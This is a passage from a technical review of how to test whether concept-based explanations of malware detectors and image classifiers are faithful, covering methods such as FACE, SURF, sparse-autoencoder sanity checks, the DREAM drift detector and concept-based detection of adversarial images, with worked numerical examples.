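| The concept can be read from the activations | Train a separator on some programs and check it on others | Whether later layers use the information |
| It helps rebuild the activations | Rebuild the activations from the concepts and measure the error | Whether the remaining error matters for the verdict |
| It predicts the output | Train a surrogate on the concept scores and compare its output with the detector's | Whether the detector reaches the output the same way |
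| Changing it changes the output | Add or remove the concept in the activation and run the rest of the detector | Whether the edited activation is realistic, and what the concept means |
| Its name is right | Check the concept on new programs with and without the named behaviour | Whether the concept affects the verdict |

A concept can pass most of these tests and still mislead. Suppose a detector relies on missing digital signatures, and most of the code-injecting programs in the analyst's collection are also unsigned. The analyst looks for "code injection" and finds a direction that actually represents "unsigned". The direction separates the two groups of programs, helps rebuild the activations and predicts the verdict, and removing it lowers the malware score, but its label is wrong. The analyst could discover the mistake by testing the direction on a signed debugger that injects code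 or an unsigned program that doesn't.

### A close copy with the opposite verdict

A small example shows why rebuilding an activation accurately is not enough. An invented detector has the activation (10, 10, 1) for a malicious file. Its last layer has the weights (0, 0, 4) and a bias of −2, so the score is

0 · 10 + 0 · 10 + 4 · 1 − 2 = 2

which corresponds to a malware probability of 0.88. Suppose a factorisation method rebuilds the activation as (10, 10, 0). The squared length falls only from 201 to 200, so the copy keeps 99.5% of it. But the score is now −2, and the malware probability is 0.12.

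The copy preserved the two large numbers, which have no effect on the verdict, and lost the small one that determines it. An analyst could find easily recognisable concepts in the large numbers, but none would explain the alert.

Measuring the error more precisely wouldn't help. The copy (10, 9, 1) leaves the probability at 0.88, but it is exactly as far from the original as (10, 10, 0), so ordinary NMF scores the two equally.

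### Making the factorisation preserve predictions

FACE, which Bhusal and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, adds such a reason. It looks for the parts W and amounts U that minimise

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q), with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

Here p is the list of class probabilities that the network computes from the original activations, and q is the list it computes from the rebuilt ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p:

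KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero when the two lists are identical. In the example, it is about 1.5 for (10, 10, 0) and zero for (10, 9, 1). With λ = 1, the total is about 2.0 for the copy that reverses the verdict and 0.5 for the one that preserves it.

The guarantee comes from a standard result called Pinsker's inequality:

Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| ≤ √(2 · KL)

If the divergence is 0.02, the differences add up to at most 0.2, so in a detector with two classes the malware probability can move by at most 0.1. However, FACE does not guarantee a small divergence. Bhusal and colleagues say the divergence is whatever value the fitting achieves, which depends partly on λ.

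They compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT, the two earlier NMF methods for image classifiers, using 25 concepts per class. The deletion score in the table measures how quickly accuracy falls when they remove concepts from the activations in order of importance, and higher is better. These results are for a ResNet-34 network:

| Images | KL, ICE | KL, CRAFT | KL, FACE | Deletion, ICE | Deletion, CRAFT | Deletion, FACE |
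|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday photographs) | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |

FACE is best in every row, but the deletion scores are more informative than the divergence, which is expected to be lower because FACE minimises it. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.021 means that at most about 10% of the probability moves between classes on average. At 0.220 the limit is about 33%, which is too loose to reassure an analyst.

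In another test, Bhusal and colleagues used only images that the network had classified correctly. When CRAFT rebuilt the activations, the network classified only 40% of the train images correctly, whereas with FACE it classified every image correctly in all the classes they show.

The concepts also changed. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT highlighted the hair and FACE highlighted facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on the face. CRAFT's explanation looks more sensible but may well be less faithful here, though looking odd doesn't prove that a concept is faithful.

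*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, covering 500 ImageNet classes. FACE had a deletion score of 0.939, compared with 0.808 for CRAFT and 0.545 for ICE. One of FACE's developers took part in the study, so it isn't fully independent.

FACE has gaps that matter for security work. Bhusal and colleagues tested it only on correctly classified images, but analysts particularly need to understand false alarms. They also did not check whether people can understand its concepts. λ needs tuning for each dataset, and very large values made the concepts less faithful on ImageNet and COCO. FACE currently works only with convolutional networks, so it could be used on MalConv but not on a transformer.

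### Completeness

Completeness is a measure of how much of a model's predictive behaviour can be recovered from the concepts alone. Yeh and colleagues introduced it in 2020. They train a classifier on the concept scores and compare its accuracy with the original model's, after subtracting what guessing would achieve:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

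Suppose a detector has an accuracy of 0.98, the concepts alone give 0.90, and guessing gives 0.50. Then completeness is (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50) = 0.40 / 0.48, or about 0.83.

Both accuracies compare predictions with the correct labels, not with each other, so a completeness of 83% doesn't mean that the concepts explain 83% of the detector's decisions. The detector is wrong on 2% of files and the concept classifier on 10%. Depending on how much these errors overlap, the two models disagree on between 8% and 12% of files. Completeness also doesn't show that the detector uses the concepts. If "code injection" is a good sign of malware, a classifier can predict well from it even when the detector relies on something else.

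Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst (2026), in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, criticise this measure for another reason. A set of concepts can reproduce the predictions while covering only a small part of what the model represents. They therefore measure completeness in the activations themselves. If K is the space that the concept vectors span, their score is

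κ = variance of the activations after projection onto K / total variance of the activations

A score of 1 means that the concepts account for all the variation between inputs. In tests on artificial data with known concepts and no noise, the score matched the correct answer. The score fell as noise or the number of dimensions increased.

They then applied the measure to the concept sets that Patel and colleagues had used in Agua. They used 5,000 inputs for each of the three tasks:

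| Task | Concepts | Global completeness | Completeness for the largest components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 16 | 13.33% | 57.74% |
| Data transmission rate | 8 | 8.65% | 75.79% |
| DDoS detection | 10 | 12.67% | 62.89% |

Niedermayer and colleagues attribute the low global scores to the size of the representations, which have 3,096 dimensions in all three cases. Ten random directions would cover about 0.3% of the variance on average, so the DDoS concepts do much better than random directions. It is unclear why three such different networks would all have 3,096-dimensional activations. The figures may partly describe embeddings from a language model, which the paper also discusses, rather than the detector's own activations.

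The last column uses a second measure, designed for large and noisy representations. It keeps only the directions along which the activations vary most and finds the largest share of the variance that the concepts can cover almost completely. Niedermayer and colleagues call a result of 50–70% "moderate" and 70–90% "substantial". The figures in their text and graph differ. The graph shows 57.95% for DDoS detection and 63.65% for video quality, roughly the reverse of the values in the table, but both tasks count as moderate either way.

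This second measure probably makes the concepts look better than they are. The method reduces the DDoS representation to its ten largest components, and almost any ten concept vectors, even random ones, would span that ten-dimensional space. The result may therefore mainly show how much of the variance those ten components contain. That would also explain why data transmission got the highest score with the fewest concepts. Repeating the calculation with random vectors would show how much the actual concepts contribute.

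Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can also miss directions that vary little but are critical to the decision. The third number in (10, 10, 1) could be one of these. If it varies much less than the other two, concepts that cover only those two will score high but explain none of the verdicts.

They also used Shapley values, as SHAP does, to divide the completeness of each set among its concepts. For DDoS detection, "high request rates", "typical application behavior" and "geographic irregularities" became more important under the second measure. They consider this encouraging because it matches expert knowledge of attacks, but the match is evidence only that the explanation is plausible. The detector's inputs reveal little about geography, so a high rank for "geographic irregularities" could mean that the concept vector captures something real but is mislabeled.

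### When almost every file is benign

Overall agreement with a detector can be misleading when alerts are rare. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 10,000 files. A surrogate that labels every file benign agrees with the detector 99% of the time but explains none of the alerts. A surrogate that flags half of those 100 files and no others is much more useful, yet its agreement is only half a percentage point higher, at 99.5%.

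An analyst should therefore calculate agreement separately for flagged and unflagged files. In this example, the two surrogates agree with the detector on 0% and 50% of the flagged files. Such a breakdown would make it easier to judge the high fidelity that Patel and colleagues report for Agua on DDoS detection.

Completeness has the same weakness if the analyst uses the wrong value for chance accuracy. Suppose 1% of files are malicious, the detector has an accuracy of 0.998, and the concepts alone give 0.994. With chance accuracy set to 0.50, completeness is 0.494 / 0.498, or 0.99. But always answering "benign" would give an accuracy of 0.99. With chance accuracy set to that value, completeness is 0.004 / 0.008, or 0.50.

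### Surrogates that do too much of the work

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) argues that methods for discovering concepts in image classifiers have looked faithful largely because researchers measured faithfulness badly.

ICE's measure and C-SHAP, the measure that Yeh and colleagues use, both rely on a surrogate to turn the concepts back into a prediction. ICE's measure rebuilds the activation and passes it through the rest of the original network. C-SHAP first trains an extra network, which had about a million parameters in Kumar and Ahuja's experiment. A person who sees only a list of concepts and their importance can't do these calculations in their head. Neither measure uses the importance scores, so those scores could be completely wrong without affecting the result.

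The other criticism is of deletion tests, which remove important concepts and measure how far performance falls. It isn't clear how to remove one concept without disturbing others, and the edited activation may be unlike anything the network normally produces, which can make the network behave unpredictably.

Kumar and Ahuja propose SURF, which uses only what the explanation contains. For each class, it multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance and adds up the results. It then compares these scores with the network's own scores for every class. One of its measures is the probability error:

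½ Σ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

where p is the network's probability for each class and p̂ is the surrogate's. An error of 0 is perfect.

To compare the measures, they needed explanations whose faithfulness they already knew. They used the weights of the network's last layer as a perfect explanation, then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and finally replaced the concept directions as well. A sound measure should give steadily worse results:

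| Explanation | C-SHAP, same top class | ICE, same top class | SURF, probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importance scores | 9.0% | 100% | 0.862 |
| Random scores and directions | 97.6% | 3.3% | 0.883 |

The C-SHAP measure scored the completely random explanation far above the perfect one. ICE's measure did not detect the random importance scores. Only SURF ranked the explanations correctly.

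Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven discovery methods on a network that sorts photographs into about a hundred classes, with five concepts per class. SAEs had the lowest probability error, 0.195. CRAFT had an error of 0.878 and ICE 0.628, even though ICE's surrogate chose the same top class as the network for 98.9% of images. They conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

That verdict is a little unfair to some of them, because SURF treats importance scores as weights in a sum. CRAFT's scores are Sobol indices, which have no sign and were never meant to add up to a class score. SURF also applies only to the last layer. Even so, the random-explanation check takes little effort, and any analyst can use it. If a measure gives a malware explanation the same score after the analyst shuffles its importance values, the measure isn't testing those values.

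The criticisms also apply to FACE, since its results come from passing rebuilt activations through the original network and from deletion tests. Using the original network can reasonably test whether the concepts preserve the information behind a verdict, but testing whether the list of concepts shown to the analyst accounts for the verdict requires a simple surrogate like SURF's. A paper could report both tests.

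*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) avoids surrogates by building an SAE into the image classifier itself. The concepts' contributions add up exactly to the class score. The colour yellow, for example, contributes 4.3% of the score for one picture of a school bus. These contributions show how much each concept counts but not whether its name is right, so *FaCT* separately measures whether each concept responds to similar things in different images. Like other built-in designs, *FaCT* can't explain an existing detector.

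### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

SAE latents often look convincing because people can describe what activates them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents can be described this way even when the network has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model describe a sample of latents, and scored each description by how well a language model could use it to tell whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent.

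In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, probably because text already consists of distinct, fairly rare words, and a random network mostly keeps them apart. An SAE can then find a latent for a particular word even though the network has learned nothing about it.

Similarly, an SAE on an untrained malware detector that receives the names of imported functions might well have a latent for CreateRemoteThread. Finding such a latent in an SAE on the trained detector would therefore be weak evidence that the detector has learned anything about code injection.

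Some of the evidence from Heap and colleagues supports SAEs, and they do not conclude that SAEs are useless. In the trained models, but not the random ones, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. The scores of trained and random models also differed more for the smallest models, which are closer in size to many detectors. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing networks in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

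In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each reproduced 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, compared with 99.9% when all the directions were equally common.

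The bias towards common directions matters for security because a detector's most important evidence may be rare. An SAE trained mostly on benign files could reproduce the detector's activations on those files very well and still have no latent for an unusual injection technique.

On the language model Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points:

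| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The directions were only partly random, since training could change each one as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at least 0.8. That leaves a lot of room for learning, because such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept unrelated to the starting point. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, one type of SAE reproduced only 0.58 of the variance, and editing scores for another fell to about 0.6. But recognising concepts from a single latent still worked about as well as before.

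Korznikov and colleagues attribute this last result to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. This is a reason for caution about Marmello's latent for cross-site scripting, which was the strongest of 12,288. Searching an SAE with random directions would show how good a match chance alone can produce. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how people evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves.

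### Different dictionaries from the same data

If an SAE finds the concepts that a model uses, training it again should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The SAEs for the language model Llama 3 8B had 131,000 latents, of which only 30% were shared. Those for the much smaller Pythia 160M had about 33,000 latents, of which 42% were shared.

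Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions. An analyst who trains one SAE may therefore find a clear latent for "keystroke logging" that a second run would miss, or the reverse. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Concept activation vectors also vary between runs, but with them the analyst at least specifies the concept in advance.

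However, *Position* (2025), a call for researchers to prioritize consistency, reports that TopK SAEs on language models can reach a consistency score of 0.80 with a suitable design. Paulo and Belrose also found that smaller dictionaries and longer training increased the overlap, which offers some hope for small detectors.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked whether the latents that fail to reappear matter. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and on average a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents appeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing the unstable ones had little effect on the model's predictions, much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often.

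They also found that the unstable latents of different runs occupy largely the same region of the activation space. For example, one run might describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might describe the same plane with (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). The information is then reproducible even though the individual latents, and any names people give them, are not.

This answer works well for language models but less well for detectors. The unstable latents mostly responded to rare surface patterns such as fragments of words. Such patterns have little influence on a language model's average prediction, but a rare fragment such as "../" may decide whether a security classifier labels a request as an attack. An analyst should measure how unstable latents affect the classification of flagged inputs before ignoring those latents.

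A practical precaution is to train several SAEs on the same detector and name only the latents that reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from the latents that recurred most often. After brief additional training, it reproduced the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

### Checking the name

A latent can fail to activate when it should, and the examples that activate it most strongly don't show these failures. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for them on Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, asked the model for ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new ones also activated the latent.

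Of 1,347 latents with very good descriptions, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts did not explain these failures. Human judges compared 62 of the texts that failed with the originals and found 79% indistinguishable, close to the 83% for real examples. Most latents did well in this test, but the average result was worse for larger dictionaries.

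It would be easy to overlook that a malware concept's name is too broad. For example, a latent named "code injection" might respond to injection through CreateRemoteThread but not to other injection techniques. An analyst who saw the latent inactive might then wrongly conclude that the detector had found no injection. The test set should therefore include several injection techniques, as well as harmless programs that import the same functions but never inject code.

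Akash and colleagues instead choose the names before searching for concepts. A language model suggests 25 concepts for each image class, and CLIP, a model that compares images with text, estimates where each one appears. Their method holds the amounts in the factorisation fixed at these estimates and learns only the directions. Its deletion score on ImageNet was 0.902, slightly below FACE's 0.939.

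An analyst could try this method on programs, using capa's labels in place of CLIP's estimates, but would still need to check the concepts' names. When the method explains a new image, it estimates the amount of each concept from the activation alone, so a concept can respond to something that merely accompanied the named property in the training data.

### Why interventions are harder on programs

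The most direct test is to change a concept and observe the output, but this is difficult to do well on a malware detector. Removing an injection routine from a real program also changes its size, import list and section layout. If only the concept's direction is removed from the activation, the routine's effects on these other features remain, so the edited activation may not correspond to any program that could run, and the detector's score for it may be meaningless.

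To test a concept's effect on the score, the analyst can replace its value with one from a real program that lacks the behaviour, instead of setting it to zero. The analyst can also make equally large changes in random directions. If these lower the score just as much, the original result doesn't show that the concept matters more than a random direction.

A stronger check is to compile two working versions of the same program, one with the injection routine and one without, and run both through the detector. If the version without the routine has a malware score 0.30 lower, removing the "code injection" concept from the other version's activation should lower its score by a similar amount. This check requires source code, which analysts seldom have for malware, but they could use open-source tools or write small test programs.

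There is also rarely a correct answer to compare an explanation with. A label records that a file is malicious, but not which evidence a detector should use. Experts have marked the malicious functions in some files, such as the 13 that He and colleagues used to test FINER, but even these marks don't show which evidence the detector uses. If an explanation points to the file's checksum instead of those functions, either the explanation is wrong or the detector really does rely on the checksum.

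### Planting a known shortcut

Researchers can create a correct answer to check concepts against by training a detector on data in which they have planted a shortcut. The original TCAV experiment did this with images, using captions as the shortcut. More recently, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) made two versions of each of several image datasets. In both versions, a misleading property was strongly linked to the correct label, but it was spread across the classes differently. Very few images broke the link in either the training or the validation data, because that is common in practice.

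The study mainly compared ways of correcting the resulting classifiers, but it also tested SpRAy, which groups attribution heatmaps to find the different strategies a classifier uses. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex and when very few images broke the link. A test on malware detectors should therefore include difficult shortcuts as well as easy ones.

It could work like this:

1. **Choose a harmless marker.** It could be an unusual section name or an unused string that doesn't affect what the program does. Check that every altered program still runs.
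2. **Make several training sets.** Add the marker to equal shares of malware and benign files in one set, as a control. In the others, add it to 70%, 90% or 99% of the malware and correspondingly few benign files.
3. **Train the same type of detector on each set.** Use several random starting points, so that one unusual training run doesn't decide the result.
4. **Measure the real effect.** Run new files through each detector with and without the marker. This shows how far the detector relies on it, and whether it learned the shortcut at all.
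5. **Explain the detectors blind.** The people who look for and name the concepts should not know what the marker is or which detectors learned it.
6. **Compare the results.** A good method finds the marker, gives it more importance where the real effect is larger, and does not report it as important in the control.

The same experiment can test each of the five claims. Suppose that removing the marker from the files lowers the average malware score from 0.90 to 0.55. An analyst finds a concept that separates marked from unmarked files perfectly, but removing that concept from the activations lowers the score only to 0.88. The concept can be read from the activations and is correctly named, but most of the marker's effect on the score must come through something else.

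An unusual string is much simpler than a behaviour, so a method that finds it might still miss code injection. A harder version of the test would use two strings. Each would be as common in benign files as in malware, but they would occur together almost only in malware. The detector would then have to learn the combination, much as it would have to combine several function calls to recognise code injection. A method that lists the two strings separately, without showing that only the pair matters, would fail this test.

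## Do concepts stay reliable when malware changes or attackers interfere?

A concept that passes every faithfulness test today can fail next year because malware and ordinary software keep changing and security companies retrain their detectors. An attacker may also alter a file to mislead the detector or its explanation.

### Why an old concept stops matching

Suppose an analyst trains a CAV for code injection mostly on programs that use CreateRemoteThread. Newer malware injects code in other ways and imports different functions, so its activations may not lie in the direction of the CAV even though the behaviour is the same. *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* describes a similar problem for detectors, where features that help classify older malware are absent from newer samples.

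Changes in harmless programs also matter. *ADAPT* traces drift to both benign and malicious software, and Schnoor and colleagues showed that a CAV depends on its non-concept examples. Retraining the detector causes a more basic problem, because it can change what the numbers in its activations mean, so the analyst has to fit the CAV again. A new sparse autoencoder may also lack some of the old one's latents. Gerasimov and colleagues observed this even when the underlying model stayed the same.

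None of this has to reduce the detector's accuracy. In an invented example, most code-injecting malware is packed in both years, and the detector relies mainly on packing:

| Out of 100 malware samples that inject code | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| The detector flags | 95 | 94 |
| The "code injection" concept recognises | 90 | 40 |

The detector still seems to work well, but its explanations now miss most of the injection. An analyst who trusts them might clean up the malicious file and overlook the process it injected code into. Conversely, if more legitimate security tools start injecting code, the detector may raise more false alarms even though the concept still identifies the behaviour correctly.

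Alharbi and Syed cite an Android malware classifier whose F1 dropped from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months. Measuring such a drop requires correct labels, which usually arrive late for malware, according to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026). The classifier's own confidence is a poor substitute because it tends to stay high even on samples unlike anything in the training data (*FARM*, 2026).

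### How DREAM builds a concept space

DREAM, a research system for Android malware, uses concepts to find apps that a classifier no longer handles well. It trains an autoencoder alongside the classifier. The encoder compresses an app's input features into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the features from that list.

Ten of these numbers stand for named behaviours, including stealing private information, remote control, demanding a ransom and downloading files secretly. The rest have no names and capture whatever else distinguishes the malware families. For a classifier that receives Drebin features, the list has 32 numbers, so 22 are unnamed.

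Training minimises a weighted sum of four errors:

1. **Reconstruction:** the rebuilt app should be close to the original.
2. **Separation:** apps from the same class should lie close together, and apps from different classes at least a distance m apart. A pair at distance d adds d² to the error if the classes match and max(0, m − d)² if they differ. This is the contrastive part of the training.
3. **Presence:** the named numbers should predict the behaviour labels. DREAM skips any label that is missing or uncertain.
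4. **Reliability:** the classifier should give the rebuilt app the same class probabilities as the original.

The last of these ties the concept space to the classifier, whose weights stay fixed at this stage. If p is the classifier's list of probabilities for the original app and q is its list for the rebuilt one, the reliability error is

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

This is close to the term that FACE adds to its factorisation. It differs from the KL divergence only by the uncertainty in p, so it also rises when the classifier is unsure about the original app.

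### Unreliable concepts as a sign of drift

DREAM's drift score combines the classifier's doubt about an app with the reliability error:

drift score = −log(largest pᵢ) − λ Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Two invented apps show what the second term adds, with λ = 1:

| App | p | q | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.43 |
| Changed | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.7) | 1.22 |

The classifier is equally confident about both apps, so a check based on confidence couldn't tell them apart. But the concept space doesn't preserve what led to the verdict on the second app, so the score rises. DREAM can calculate this score without the app's correct label or the old training data.

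*FARM* distinguishes drift that brings new classes from drift within existing ones, and DREAM's developers tested both. For new classes, they used two collections of eight malware families each, Drebin (3,317 samples from 2010–2012) and Malradar (2,589 samples from 2015–2021). They left one family at a time out of training and checked whether its apps received higher drift scores than the others. They did this for three classifiers, which took Drebin features, API call patterns (MaMaDroid) or raw instructions (DAMD) as input.

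The comparison used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance. On the Drebin collection, DREAM's average AUC was 12% higher than Transcendent's, which compares an app's uncertainty with that of earlier apps. It was 16% higher than that of CADE, which measures the distance to the nearest class in an autoencoder, and 12% higher than that of plain confidence. On Malradar, the gains were 11% over Transcendent, 8% over CADE and 15% over plain confidence. CADE did about as well as DREAM when the classifier received Drebin features, so DREAM's advantage over CADE came mainly from the other two classifiers.

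For drift within existing classes, the developers used a classifier that labels apps malicious or benign. Their data were 4,410 malicious and 43,641 benign apps, and they counted an app as drifting if the classifier got it wrong. The average results for 2016–2020 were:

| Drift detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| CADE | 0.645 |
| Classifier's confidence | 0.647 |
| Transcendent | 0.660 |
| HCC | 0.667 |
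| HCC, linked to the classifier as in DREAM | 0.731 |
| DREAM | 0.791 |

HCC is an earlier method that learns distances between malware families. Linking HCC more closely to the classifier accounts for about half of the gap between it and DREAM, so a good deal of DREAM's advantage may not come from named behaviours. DREAM was not tested without the behaviour labels, which would have shown how much they contribute.

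*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. It flags unfamiliar images by comparing patterns of active SAE latents, and its results changed little once the dictionary was large enough. But rejecting unfamiliar inputs is easier than understanding them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that latents with few false alarms on new kinds of images don't necessarily detect a concept robustly.

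### Correcting a concept to update the classifier

When DREAM flags an app, it also looks for the behaviours that make the app unusual. It replaces some of the app's concept values with those of a typical member of the predicted family and searches for the replacements that make the app look ordinary.

The analyst can then correct both the family and the behaviours. The GhostCtrl family, for example, steals private information, sends texts, makes calls and gives an attacker remote control, but only some variants demand a ransom. An analyst can record the common behaviours once for the whole family and leave the ransom behaviour unspecified.

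DREAM then retrains the classifier and the autoencoder together. The corrected family label affects the classifier directly. The corrected behaviours directly affect only the autoencoder, but they also influence the classifier through the reliability error, which now depends on both models. Correcting a behaviour changes how the decoder rebuilds the app, and the classifier is trained to treat the original and rebuilt versions alike.

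The developers compared this with retraining the classifier on corrected family labels alone. The table shows F1 on Malradar when analysts labelled 20 or 100 new apps:

| Classifier's input | 20 apps, labels alone | 20 apps, DREAM | 100 apps, labels alone | 100 apps, DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin features | 0.291 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.982 |
| API-call patterns (MaMaDroid) | 0.623 | 0.718 | 0.821 | 0.839 |
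| Instructions (DAMD) | 0.454 | 0.683 | 0.768 | 0.811 |

DREAM helped in every case, and it helped most with Drebin features and few labels. It also did better when some labels were wrong. With 50 labelled apps from the Drebin collection, 10% of them mislabelled, its F1 was 0.945, compared with 0.822 for labels alone.

DREAM's developers report that it needs 76.6% fewer newly labelled samples than the best existing method to reach the same accuracy with a Drebin classifier. In one of their examples, DREAM passed 90% accuracy with 20 apps and the ordinary method with 100. The ordinary method had reached 86% with 50 apps, and they tested nothing between 50 and 100, so it might have passed 90% with somewhat fewer than 100. The 76.6% figure also covers only the number of apps labelled, not the extra time needed to correct behaviours, although recording them once per family keeps that time small.

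### Do DREAM's concepts explain the original classifier?

DREAM's concepts explain the classifier only in a limited sense. Its encoder receives the app's input features rather than the classifier's activations, so its connection to the classifier is looser than Agua's. The reliability error shows that the concept space as a whole preserves the classifier's output, but not that the classifier uses the concept "remote control", because the 22 unnamed numbers could carry all the information that matters for the verdict.

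An analyst could test how the "remote control" concept affects the classifier's output by changing only that concept's value, using the decoder to rebuild the app's features and running them through the classifier. But the decoder might produce a combination of features that no real app has. Once DREAM has updated the classifier, the concepts describe the new version, so they can't explain alerts the old one raised.

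Another weakness is that, with few exceptions, every app in a family has the same behaviour labels. The autoencoder can therefore learn to recognise a family such as FakeInstaller and reproduce its labels without learning what any of the behaviours look like.

The results fit this suspicion. DREAM identified behaviours with almost 100% accuracy on new apps from families it had seen in training, but with around 66% accuracy on families it hadn't seen. In the Drebin collection, the eight families have 22 behaviours out of a possible 80, so always answering "absent" would be 72.5% accurate if all families and behaviours counted equally. DREAM's named behaviours were therefore less reliable for unfamiliar families, whose apps an analyst would most want explained. The developers warn that explanations for these apps may be inaccurate, and they rely on analysts to correct them.

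The DREAM paper also tested drift explanations by replacing the behaviours each method picked out, then measuring what share of the family's training apps had a drift score at least as high as the altered app's. The average share was 0.391 for DREAM, 0.351 for CADE's explanation method and 0.144 for random choice. DREAM's lead over CADE is small, and the test used DREAM's own drift score.

### Manipulated images

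Attackers can cause more sudden changes than drift does. *Interpretable adversarial example detection via high-level concept activation vector* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses concepts to detect images that someone has altered to fool a classifier, with changes too slight for a person to notice. In one example, the most important concepts for a normal picture of a banana showed the banana, but those for the altered version showed the background.

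TCAV normally describes a whole class, so the researchers adapted it to single images. They used ACE to find concepts in normal images of each class and calculated a CAV for each concept. For a new image, they measured how sensitive the predicted class's score was to each concept. A linear classifier then used these sensitivities to predict whether the image was altered.

They tested three networks trained on ImageNet, using 100 classes and eight kinds of manipulation:

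| Network | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy for a class | Altered images found | Best earlier method, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 97.9% | 89.3% | 95.8% | 92.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 95.6% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| ResNet34 | 98.0% | 91.4% | 96.1% | 91.6% |

Half of the images were normal, so these figures imply that the method raised almost no false alarms and that nearly all its errors were altered images it missed. It was most accurate when the manipulation changed many concepts. Accuracy was 100% for Siberian huskies, where all five of the most important concepts changed, and 89% for stingrays, where only one did.

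The experiment was easier than real use in two ways. Li, Tan and colleagues trained and tested the detection method on the same eight kinds of manipulation, and they acknowledge that it may not generalise to others. They also seem to have grouped the altered images by original class and used that class's concepts, but a deployed system has only the predicted class. If the network classifies an altered picture of a husky as a stingray, the system would have to use the stingray concepts, and the contrast might be weaker.

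### Why programs are different

The result doesn't carry over directly to malware, because the method relies on a property of images. Slightly changing every pixel leaves the object intact, so a large shift in concepts contradicts what a person can see. With programs, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the program still does the same thing. Changing one byte can stop it from running, while adding a megabyte of unused data may not affect its behaviour.

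Normal examples are also less stable in security than in image classification. Huskies look much the same from year to year, so a sudden shift in their concepts is suspicious. Malware concepts shift through ordinary drift, and the concepts of harmless programs can shift after an update. A detector that treated every shift as an attack would raise many false alarms.

A fair test would use malware that has been altered to evade the detector but still runs and behaves as before. It would compare these programs with new versions of legitimate software and with new malware that hasn't been altered this way. If the method separated the altered programs from both groups, concept shifts would be useful evidence of manipulation.

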